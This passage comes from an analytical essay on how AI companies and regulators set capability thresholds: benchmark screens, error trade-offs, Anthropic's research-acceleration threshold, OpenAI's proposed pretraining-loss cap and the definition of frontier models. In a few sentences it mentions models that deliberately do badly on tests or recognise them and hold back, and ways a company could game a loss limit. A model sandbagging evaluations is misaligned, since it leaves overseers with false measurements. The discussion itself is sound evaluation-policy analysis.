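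Evidence from individual models is mixed. CAISI's overall and cybersecurity rankings of GLM-5.2 agreed fairly well. GPT-6.2 Astra, however, scored about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index without a clear gain in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes "mixed changes" on biology benchmarks and no distinct jump. According to Mowshowitz, the new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology and slightly better on those for the Critical level. Tests for a level that a model has already reached may have little room for improvement, so this is weak evidence that its biology skills did not improve. If they didn't, a screen based on the general score would have raised a false alarm, but the only consequence would have been some extra testing.

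A specialist that the screen lets through is more worrying. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduces a model trained to find software flaws and confirm that attackers could exploit them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for the life sciences, with separate assessments for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement. OpenAI knows what it trained these models for, so it is unlikely to overlook the danger, but a regulator that saw only their general scores might miss it.

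Adding a few short tests in each dangerous domain would make the screen much safer. Google may use light versions of its dangerous-capability tests in this way. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering a full assessment when a model gains a new kind of ability that could help with laboratory work, even if its general scores are below the frontier.

### Dangers missing from the list

Separate thresholds protect only against the dangers someone has listed, and the three companies' lists differ. Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold, although it gives Claude Fable extra protections against cyber misuse. Google has a threshold for manipulation, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can measure the relevant ability, so a danger that nobody knows how to test won't get a threshold.

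Such gaps matter because Google treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk. If a general score jumps while every domain score stays below its limit, some untested ability may have jumped too. That gives the developer a reason to look for new dangers before release, though the general score won't show where to look.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". High precision means most alarms are correct, and high recall means the tests catch most dangerous models. With noisy tests, raising one usually lowers the other.

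Needless restrictions have drawbacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity. When that happens to developers using the API, the task stops. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. But failing to identify a dangerous model could be far worse, since OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

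Suppose p is the probability that a model is dangerous, M is the cost of leaving a dangerous model unrestricted, and N is the cost of restricting a harmless one. If the safeguards work, restricting the model has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)N, which means when

p > N/(M + N).

If failing to restrict a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as restricting a safe one, a company should restrict any model that has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous.

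OpenAI has reasoned similarly in doubtful cases. In 2025, it treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as High in biology. It said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose a "precautionary approach", according to a passage preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to web pages. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It tightened security immediately and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

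The choice of cut-off determines which mistake is more common. Suppose a biology test has 100 questions, and a model is dangerous if it would correctly answer at least 70% of all possible questions of that kind.

| Rule | Chance of restricting a harmless model (true score 65%) | Chance of missing a dangerous model (true score 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict if the model scores 75% or more | 2% | 45% |
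| Restrict if it scores 70% or more | 17% | 10% |
| Restrict unless it scores 61% or less | 77% | 0.1% |

Each extra threshold adds a chance of a false alarm. Under the middle rule, a model with a 17% chance of a false alarm in each of three domains has a 43% chance of at least one, if the errors are independent. An average would be less noisy, but it would miss specialists such as B and D.

Demanding stronger evidence in each domain before raising an alarm, the usual statistical remedy, would let dangerous models through more often. A company that most wants to avoid misses can instead require evidence that the model is below every limit, as the last rule in the table does for biology. If each test is at the 5% level, a model that is over any limit has at most a 5% chance of passing them all, however many domains there are, as in the test for dominance. This rule causes many false alarms,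 but using more questions reduces them. With 1,000 questions, it would restrict the harmless model only about 5% of the time, down from 77%.

A model may refuse to answer test questions or deliberately do badly, and attackers may later find better ways to use it. These problems mostly make models look less dangerous than they are, and adding more questions won't fix that. It therefore makes sense to allow for underestimates, as OpenAI and Google do. OpenAI tests versions that rarely refuse, gives them the best tools available, and still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical Capability Levels to warn it if a model might reach a level before the next full assessment.

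### When tests in one domain disagree

A company usually has several tests for each domain, and the right way to combine them depends on what they measure. Averaging makes sense for tests of the same ability because it reduces noise. If the tests cover different steps of one task, a model has to pass all of them to be dangerous. But if they cover different routes to the same harm, passing one is enough, and a dangerous model could still have a low average.

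OpenAI leaves the decision to people. Each of its automated tests has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which considers all the evidence, including how reliable each test is. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for deeper research, such as tests by outside experts or laboratory studies. The company's top leadership makes the final decision.

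This lets the group discount a faulty test, but it makes the verdict hard for outsiders to predict or check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the policy, says the policy contains hardly any information about the tests themselves. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for a strong written argument that the model is safe.

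After the warning on August 7, OpenAI ran more tests, and on September 1 it concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the assessment combined public and private benchmarks with expert judgement. Either of two abilities would have been enough for a Critical rating, even with a poor result on the other: developing working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal.

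OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology, but this verdict was less clear-cut. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the High and Critical levels, and some assessments that are only "informational". Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes two of the more unusual ones. In one, the research company Sequitur measured how much of a simulated laboratory project Astra could do by itself. The project involved harmless organisms and was equivalent to several weeks of work. In the other, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of Astra without safeguards, and found that it struggled to combine known concepts in creative or novel ways.

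The experts' finding is reassuring but doesn't rule out the Critical level. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, but one way for a model to reach Critical is to help an expert develop a new threat, and an expert might supply the creativity the model lacks. The other way is to do all the engineering without people, given the right tools. The simulated laboratory project came closer to measuring this, but OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be concerning, so that test couldn't settle the matter either. Mowshowitz doubts that the model is at the Critical level but isn't confident, and worries that it may have recognised the tests and held back. Outsiders could check the next verdict more easily if OpenAI published a threshold for the laboratory test before running it again.

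## Can one number show how fast AI is advancing, or cap it?

One capability threshold in Anthropic's policy, for AI systems that automate research, can be met if AI as a whole starts improving twice as fast. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies agree on a limit to AI development, set partly by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text.

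### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two tests for this threshold, and meeting either is enough. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is whether Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".

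The new pace has to be double each of two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI made no significant contribution to AI research. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such a contribution, over at least three generations of models. Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, it must think the trend would likely lead to even greater acceleration.

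Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two ordinary years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, an ordinary year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, which together are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power. These gains multiply from year to year, so a year at double the rate has to bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one (9 × 2).

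Doubling the overall rate of AI progress takes more than doubling the rate of algorithmic progress. If computing power still only triples in a year, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. If AI merely doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise 9-fold. Combined with the growth in computing power, that would be a 27-fold gain, or one and a half years of ordinary progress. Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

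Meeting the threshold does not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans more ambitious security research, complete logs of critical development work and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It commits to delaying development for safety reasons if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

### Why a speed-up depends on the scale

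We can show that AI is advancing twice as fast only if we have a scale on which each point represents the same amount of progress, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of heating. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale. Every measure tracks something related to capability, not capability itself, so a small gain on the measure can be a large gain in capability, or the reverse.

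Suppose the leading model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, doubles every year. The last column below uses METR's formula with a slope of 1.

| Year | Time horizon | Doublings since the start | Success on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 4 | 80% |
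| 5 | 32 hours | 5 | 89% |

Progress is accelerating when measured in hours, with a gain of 1 hour in the first year and 16 in the last. It is steady when measured in doublings. When measured by success on four-hour tasks, it speeds up and then slows down, with yearly gains of 13, 17, 17, 13 and 9 points. All three measures put the models in the same order, so we can't use a ranking to decide which description is right.

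The mathematics is simple. Let c be capability on one scale and f(c) the same capability on another, where f always rises. The rate of progress on the new scale is f′(c) times the old rate. If the old rate goes from r₁ to r₂ as capability goes from c₁ to c₂, the speed-up on the new scale is

(r₂/r₁) × (f′(c₂)/f′(c₁)).

The second factor can create or remove an acceleration. It equals 1 in every case only if f is a straight line, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

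A sudden change of pace is more robust to rescaling than a gradual one. Capability is almost the same just before and just after the change, so the second factor is close to 1 for any smooth rescaling. But a company releases only a few leading models a year, so analysts have to average over long periods, during which that factor can change a lot.

Anthropic's definition, which compares one year of progress with two years at the baseline, still depends on the choice of scale. Nobody knows which model the baseline would have produced after two years, so somebody has to extend the old trend, and a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. If we did know that model, we would only have to check whether the actual model was at least as good.

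The ECI has equal intervals only in the sense that each extra point multiplies a model's predicted odds on a given benchmark by the same factor. This follows from the shape of the curve the method assumes, and it doesn't show that every point adds equally to a model's usefulness for research.

The choice of measure matters with real data too. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while METR's time horizons began rising 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Measured by ECI, AI progress nearly doubled in speed before AI agents could do much research. Anthropic's condition about the cause of a speed-up is meant to exclude such cases.

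### Which models, and from what date?

Anthropic tracks how fast its models are improving with the AECI, its own version of the ECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic introduced the AECI in its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, using both internal and external tests. A line fitted to eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

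The speed-up depended heavily on the breakpoint, the date when the old trend gives way to the new one. In the Mythos Preview system card, moving the breakpoint reportedly changed the speed-up from 1.86 to 4.28 times. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose progress followed the old line until T years before Mythos Preview and then went straight to the new score. The new slope is 13.6 + 5.8/T, so the speed-up is about 1 + 0.43/T. With the same scores, the speed-up is about 1.9 if the break came six months before Mythos Preview and about 4.2 if it came seven weeks before.

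One high score is also not enough to tell a faster trend from a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the old trend line. It didn't affect the trend of the best score, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher.

Later models added evidence but did not settle the question. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew a METR graph of AECI scores on which the recent trend rises by about 29 points a year. A jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fitted the data well. METR had argued against a jump with no change of slope, but not against this combination. Under the combination, the rate of progress would have less than doubled, although total progress since the old trend would be about as large as with a doubled rate.

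### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR had much better access than other outsiders. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal results for released and unreleased models, its computing power, staffing and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change.

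*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If we treat that range as symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its middle is just under 2, so the odds that the pace has doubled are close to even. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

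The drop to 1.4 raises the question of whose progress to count. A company that is catching up can improve faster than before while the world's best models improve at their usual pace. The threshold is meant to detect a company whose AI is speeding up its own research. The phrase "AI aggregate capabilities" seems to describe the whole field, but averaging over other companies could hide such a speedup.

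The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later, from training its models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. If so, coding agents need not have caused the speed-up.

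METR partly allowed for this in its own estimate. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Suppose the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would now be 1.2, so AI has made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. On a strict reading of Anthropic's first baseline, the pace would have to reach 2.4, twice the pace without AI.

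Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

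### How Anthropic's verdict changed

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but METR considered the results consistent with progress roughly on trend.

In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the factor-of-2 threshold by July 15, though most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. The uncertainty is so large that 1.97 and 2 are practically the same result, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

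On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still described the model's ability to speed up internal research as "in line with current trends". Anthropic then changed its assessment in the prospectus for its share sale. The first version, on October 26, warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, Anthropic added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it reported that it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

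A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It added that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. On September 23, METR (2026) had similarly judged that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results.

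Zinner notes that both of Anthropic's statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where its research is going. A rate of progress describes a series of models, so it is unclear what it would mean for one model to meet the second test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, still objected to Anthropic's verdict on the model, because METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, had gone further on November 6 in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reading the assessment as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. As Cotra summarizes the rule, the current pace is compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. That rate is easier to double than a baseline that includes recent improvements from other causes.

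It makes sense for a safety rule to rely on forecasts, because by the time benchmark results show a faster trend, the research behind them is months old and safeguards would arrive late. But forecasts are harder to check than benchmark results, and METR's list of redacted material includes Anthropic's forecasts for future models. The filing does not give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

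### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

Anthropic's threshold leads to extra safeguards, but a number could also serve as a cap that no company may cross until it has met certain conditions. OpenAI's chief scientist proposes such limits in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most modern AI methods harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Progress in that process should therefore be a better guide to the course of AI than scores on particular tasks.

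In pretraining, a model learns to predict text one token at a time. If it gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, its loss on a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss. Lower loss and lower perplexity both mean better predictions. OpenAI keeps some code from its own systems out of training and measures loss on it. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the correct token typically received a probability of 37% at a loss of 0.99 and 47% at 0.76.

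Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is close to 50%, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, which proposes that developers agree on a first limit, using "perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

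A limit on loss has an advantage over separate thresholds for dangerous skills, because nobody has to predict which skill will appear. It also applies early, before reinforcement learning makes the model more useful. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's loss curve too, but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

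### Models whose loss and capability disagree

The most basic drawback is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists examples from Kaplan's reply.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

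GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss, but their AECI scores are 130, 133 and 140.

GPT-4.5 and o3 are a harder case for a single limit. GPT-4.5 predicts text better, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the AECI, so neither dominates the other. A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, while a rule against any AECI above 145 would have stopped o3 and allowed GPT-4.5. The AECI combines tests of what the finished models can do, so o3 was probably more capable and the loss limit would have stopped the wrong model.

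Pachocki acknowledges that loss doesn't reflect advances outside pretraining, and his proposal includes "other measurements". If developers had to stop when either loss or the AECI crossed its limit, the rule would cover both models, and nobody would have to decide how many AECI points equal a given fall in loss.

### A sevenfold acceleration that other measures miss

OpenAI's data led to another disagreement about pace. The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one.

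The ratio of recent to earlier progress can be large partly because earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although OpenAI's models improved greatly through later training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In that case, loss would have fallen steeply even if AI had not sped up the research, and the recent rate may not last.

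Measurement error could also explain part of the break. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could hide progress and make the early trend look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the graph's shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out data.

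Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, shows a matching break. The MCI appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). In a note of December 5, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesizes that this may be because models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas most benchmarks let a model reason at length, so an improvement in loss need not bring an equal improvement in benchmark scores. The note had less review than METR's usual reports.

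OpenAI's training history suggests a simpler possibility. If reinforcement learning drove most progress until 2025 and pretraining contributed more in 2026, an overall index could rise steadily while loss stayed flat and then fell sharply. Either way, a rule that applies when the pace of progress doubles would clearly be triggered by the loss data, but not by the other two measures.

### Can companies share a limit on loss?

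Losses from different companies are not yet comparable. Each company uses its own code as the test text, so only the slopes of Kaplan's curve and OpenAI's can be compared. Davidmanheim points out that tokenizers are another problem, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's.

Suppose one model divides a text into 1,000 tokens and another divides it into 1,500, and both give the whole text the same probability. If the first has a loss of 1.00 per token, the second has a loss of 0.67, because the same total is spread over more tokens. The second would be past a limit of 0.70 and the first would not, although they predict the text equally well.

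Differences in tokenizers and test text are the easiest problem to solve. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the effect of the tokenizer, and all companies could use the same test text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), three researchers at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, expect that a third party could make a shared data set fairly easily. The text would have to stay secret, since a model that had already seen it would get a misleadingly low loss.

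Gaming is harder to prevent, because a company can stay under the cap by making its model look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite loss on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company could use subtler ones. If line breaks make up 5% of the tokens in the test, and a company trains its model to give each of them a tenth of the proper probability, the loss rises by 0.05 × ln 10 ≈ 0.115, enough to lift a model from 0.69 to above 0.80. A little extra training could later restore the right probabilities.

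Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model briefly to bring out any ability the company has hidden. They admit that what counts as gaming may sometimes be unclear, because a company might have good reasons to change its tokenizer or to train its model to predict several tokens at once. They still consider loss harder to manipulate than a written argument that a model is safe, because loss is a concrete measurement.

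Kaplan's most serious objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include behaviour the developers did not intend. Larsen and colleagues agree that the cap might not hold back progress for long. They think further training could plausibly turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems without exceeding the cap.

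They reply that this makes the proposal incomplete but not harmful. A limit on loss could still slow progress, and companies could later add limits on other kinds of training. The limit could do harm if it distracted from better rules, but they think the benefit of setting any real standard probably outweighs that risk.

A cap would also let unused research build up. If companies can't train better models but keep finding more efficient methods, they can make a large leap when the cap ends or someone breaks it. At the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, a two-year cap would leave a ninefold efficiency gain unused. A company outside the agreement could also get the methods through theft or leaks. Larsen and colleagues answer that almost every way of slowing AI has a similar effect, and that the delay is still worthwhile unless the later leap does more harm than the extra time does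 good. Companies could also lift the cap gradually. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted algorithmic research.

Overall, they judge that the proposal would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development, and they would support it only if a reasonable third party applied the limit. Pachocki's essay does not name one. OpenAI showed in September that a company can decide on its own to stop. According to The Rupture Brief, its leaders wrote on November 30 that it had paused the training and evaluation of its top models, at a real competitive disadvantage. But a promise to stop at a given loss is harder to trust if each company calculates the loss itself.

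Kaplan wants companies to use several measures instead. oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds three that describe the company more than its models: how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor these figures. This would address the problem of trust better than a shared formula, provided the evaluators may publish what they find. METR's experience in November, when Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, suggests permission to publish will be hard to get.

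## When does a model count as frontier, or as more capable than its predecessors?

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused "the general release of new frontier models" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's safety policy uses "frontier" without defining it, so outsiders can't tell which models the pause covers. Other rules apply when a new model is more capable than the ones before it. Both "frontier" and "more capable" are ambiguous when each of two models is better than the other at some tasks.

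### Definitions in laws and policies

When the Frontier Model Forum was founded in 2023, it defined frontier models as large-scale models that surpass the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this definition can apply only to a new model at the time of its release, because no existing model can surpass the most advanced existing ones. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies signed around a summit in Seoul in 2024, cover models that match or surpass the most advanced ones.

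The EU's AI Act (2024) imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single steps of arithmetic), though a developer can argue that its model is an exception. Epoch AI describes this threshold as one of a growing number based on computing power. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group, after considering criteria such as benchmark results, autonomy and the number of business users.

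California's SB 53 (2025) classifies a general-purpose model as frontier based only on the amount of computation used to train it. Training must have taken more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Companies' policies are vaguer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends measures for every "frontier developer" but does not define the term. Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must analyse their risks, without giving smaller ones needless work. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework covered frontier models that the company planned to release, and gave o1 and o3 as examples.

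| Source | Key words or test | Kind of definition |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models" | Relative |
| Seoul commitments | "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | Relative |
| EU AI Act | "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models | Relative, with a presumption based on compute |
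| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Compute |
| Anthropic's policy | "Frontier developer", "frontier model" | Undefined |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Examples only | Undefined |

### Three readings of "match or exceed"

Suppose the four invented models are the only ones that exist. A leads in coding and mathematics, B in biology and D in cybersecurity. The phrase "match or exceed the most advanced models" could then mean any of three things.

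| Reading | Requirement | Models that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| On some ability | The highest score on at least one test | A, B and D |
| On every ability | The highest score on all four tests | None |
| Overall | The highest mean score | A |

The second reading would make most rules useless. No model led every test in the Artificial Analysis index when version 5 came out, so a law using this reading might well have covered nobody.

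Under the overall reading, one model always leads, but a small change in the weights can make it B instead of A. "Match" also has to be defined with a margin. A and B qualify if the margin is one point below the highest mean, and D also qualifies if it is five points.

The first reading covers all the specialists, but it can cover more models as tests are added, and almost any model might be the best at something. The Seoul definition narrows the group to highly capable general-purpose systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A regulator could narrow it further by counting only abilities that could cause serious harm. Only B and D in the table would then qualify, and A would not, despite its higher mean.

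This narrower version of the first reading seems to fit the purpose of the EU's rule best. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and one dangerous ability is enough to create such a risk. But the Act does not specify how to combine different abilities, and the compute presumption lets regulators avoid the question in most cases.

All three readings have the weakness of depending on what other models can do. If a rival released a model that scored 90 on every test, A, B and D would all stop being frontier models, even though B would be just as useful as before to someone making a biological weapon. A relative definition is reasonable for deciding where to look for new dangers, but a poor basis for removing safeguards. The absolute thresholds for separate domains discussed earlier don't have this problem.

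### When a new model needs a fresh analysis

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It sometimes has to analyse a model between reports, for example when it publicly releases one that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The comparison includes models for which it has analysed risks from chemical and biological weapons, automated research, or sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings. Anthropic's policy does not define "significantly".

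Suppose that Anthropic has analysed A and then releases D. If "more capable" means better overall, D needs no new analysis, because its mean is 5 points lower, even though it leads by 35 points in cybersecurity. If it means better at everything, D still needs none, because A is ahead in coding and mathematics. D needs an analysis only if being better at some ability is enough. Even then, the analysis might not cover hacking, because the policy does not list cybersecurity among its risks. D's 10-point lead in biology might get Anthropic's attention instead.

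A regular report would eventually cover D, since each one covers all publicly released models. But a report can describe the situation as it was up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may come six months later. A model released just after the first report's cut-off date could therefore go unanalysed for about seven months, which is a long time when the leading companies are often only a few months apart.

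Anthropic uses a better test for models that it deploys only internally. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than the models already analysed. The test compares risks instead of general capability, so a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at AI research would count.

An older version of the policy was more precise. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. Either of two conditions was enough:

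- The model's results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains showed at least a fourfold gain in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

The senior official in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time.

In Anthropic's later example, effective compute ordinarily grows 9-fold a year, so a fourfold gain takes log 4/log 9 of a year, or about 7.6 months. The six-month limit would usually come first. At double that pace, a fourfold gain takes less than four months, so the fourfold condition matters more.

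Comparing each model with the last one fully assessed also accounts for gains that build up over several small updates. If three successive updates each bring a 1.6-fold gain, the total gain over the assessed model is about 4.1-fold, so the third update needs an assessment. A rule that compared each update only with the one before it would not require an assessment for any of the three.

Like any index, effective compute works well if a model's scores all rise together, as they tend to when a developer trains a bigger version of the same model. But D is better than A at biology and cybersecurity and worse at coding and mathematics, so the result of comparing them depends on which tests count as relevant to risk and how the company combines them.

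The six-month condition avoids that choice because it doesn't require ranking the models. But it may require testing a model that has barely changed. Anthropic earlier used a three-month interval but found that it forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

The old and new approaches could work well together. A gain in any one dangerous domain could trigger a fresh analysis, and so could reaching a fixed time limit, in case the quick tests miss something. This would catch D immediately, without Anthropic having to decide whether D is more capable than A overall.

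### Inheriting an earlier model's assessment

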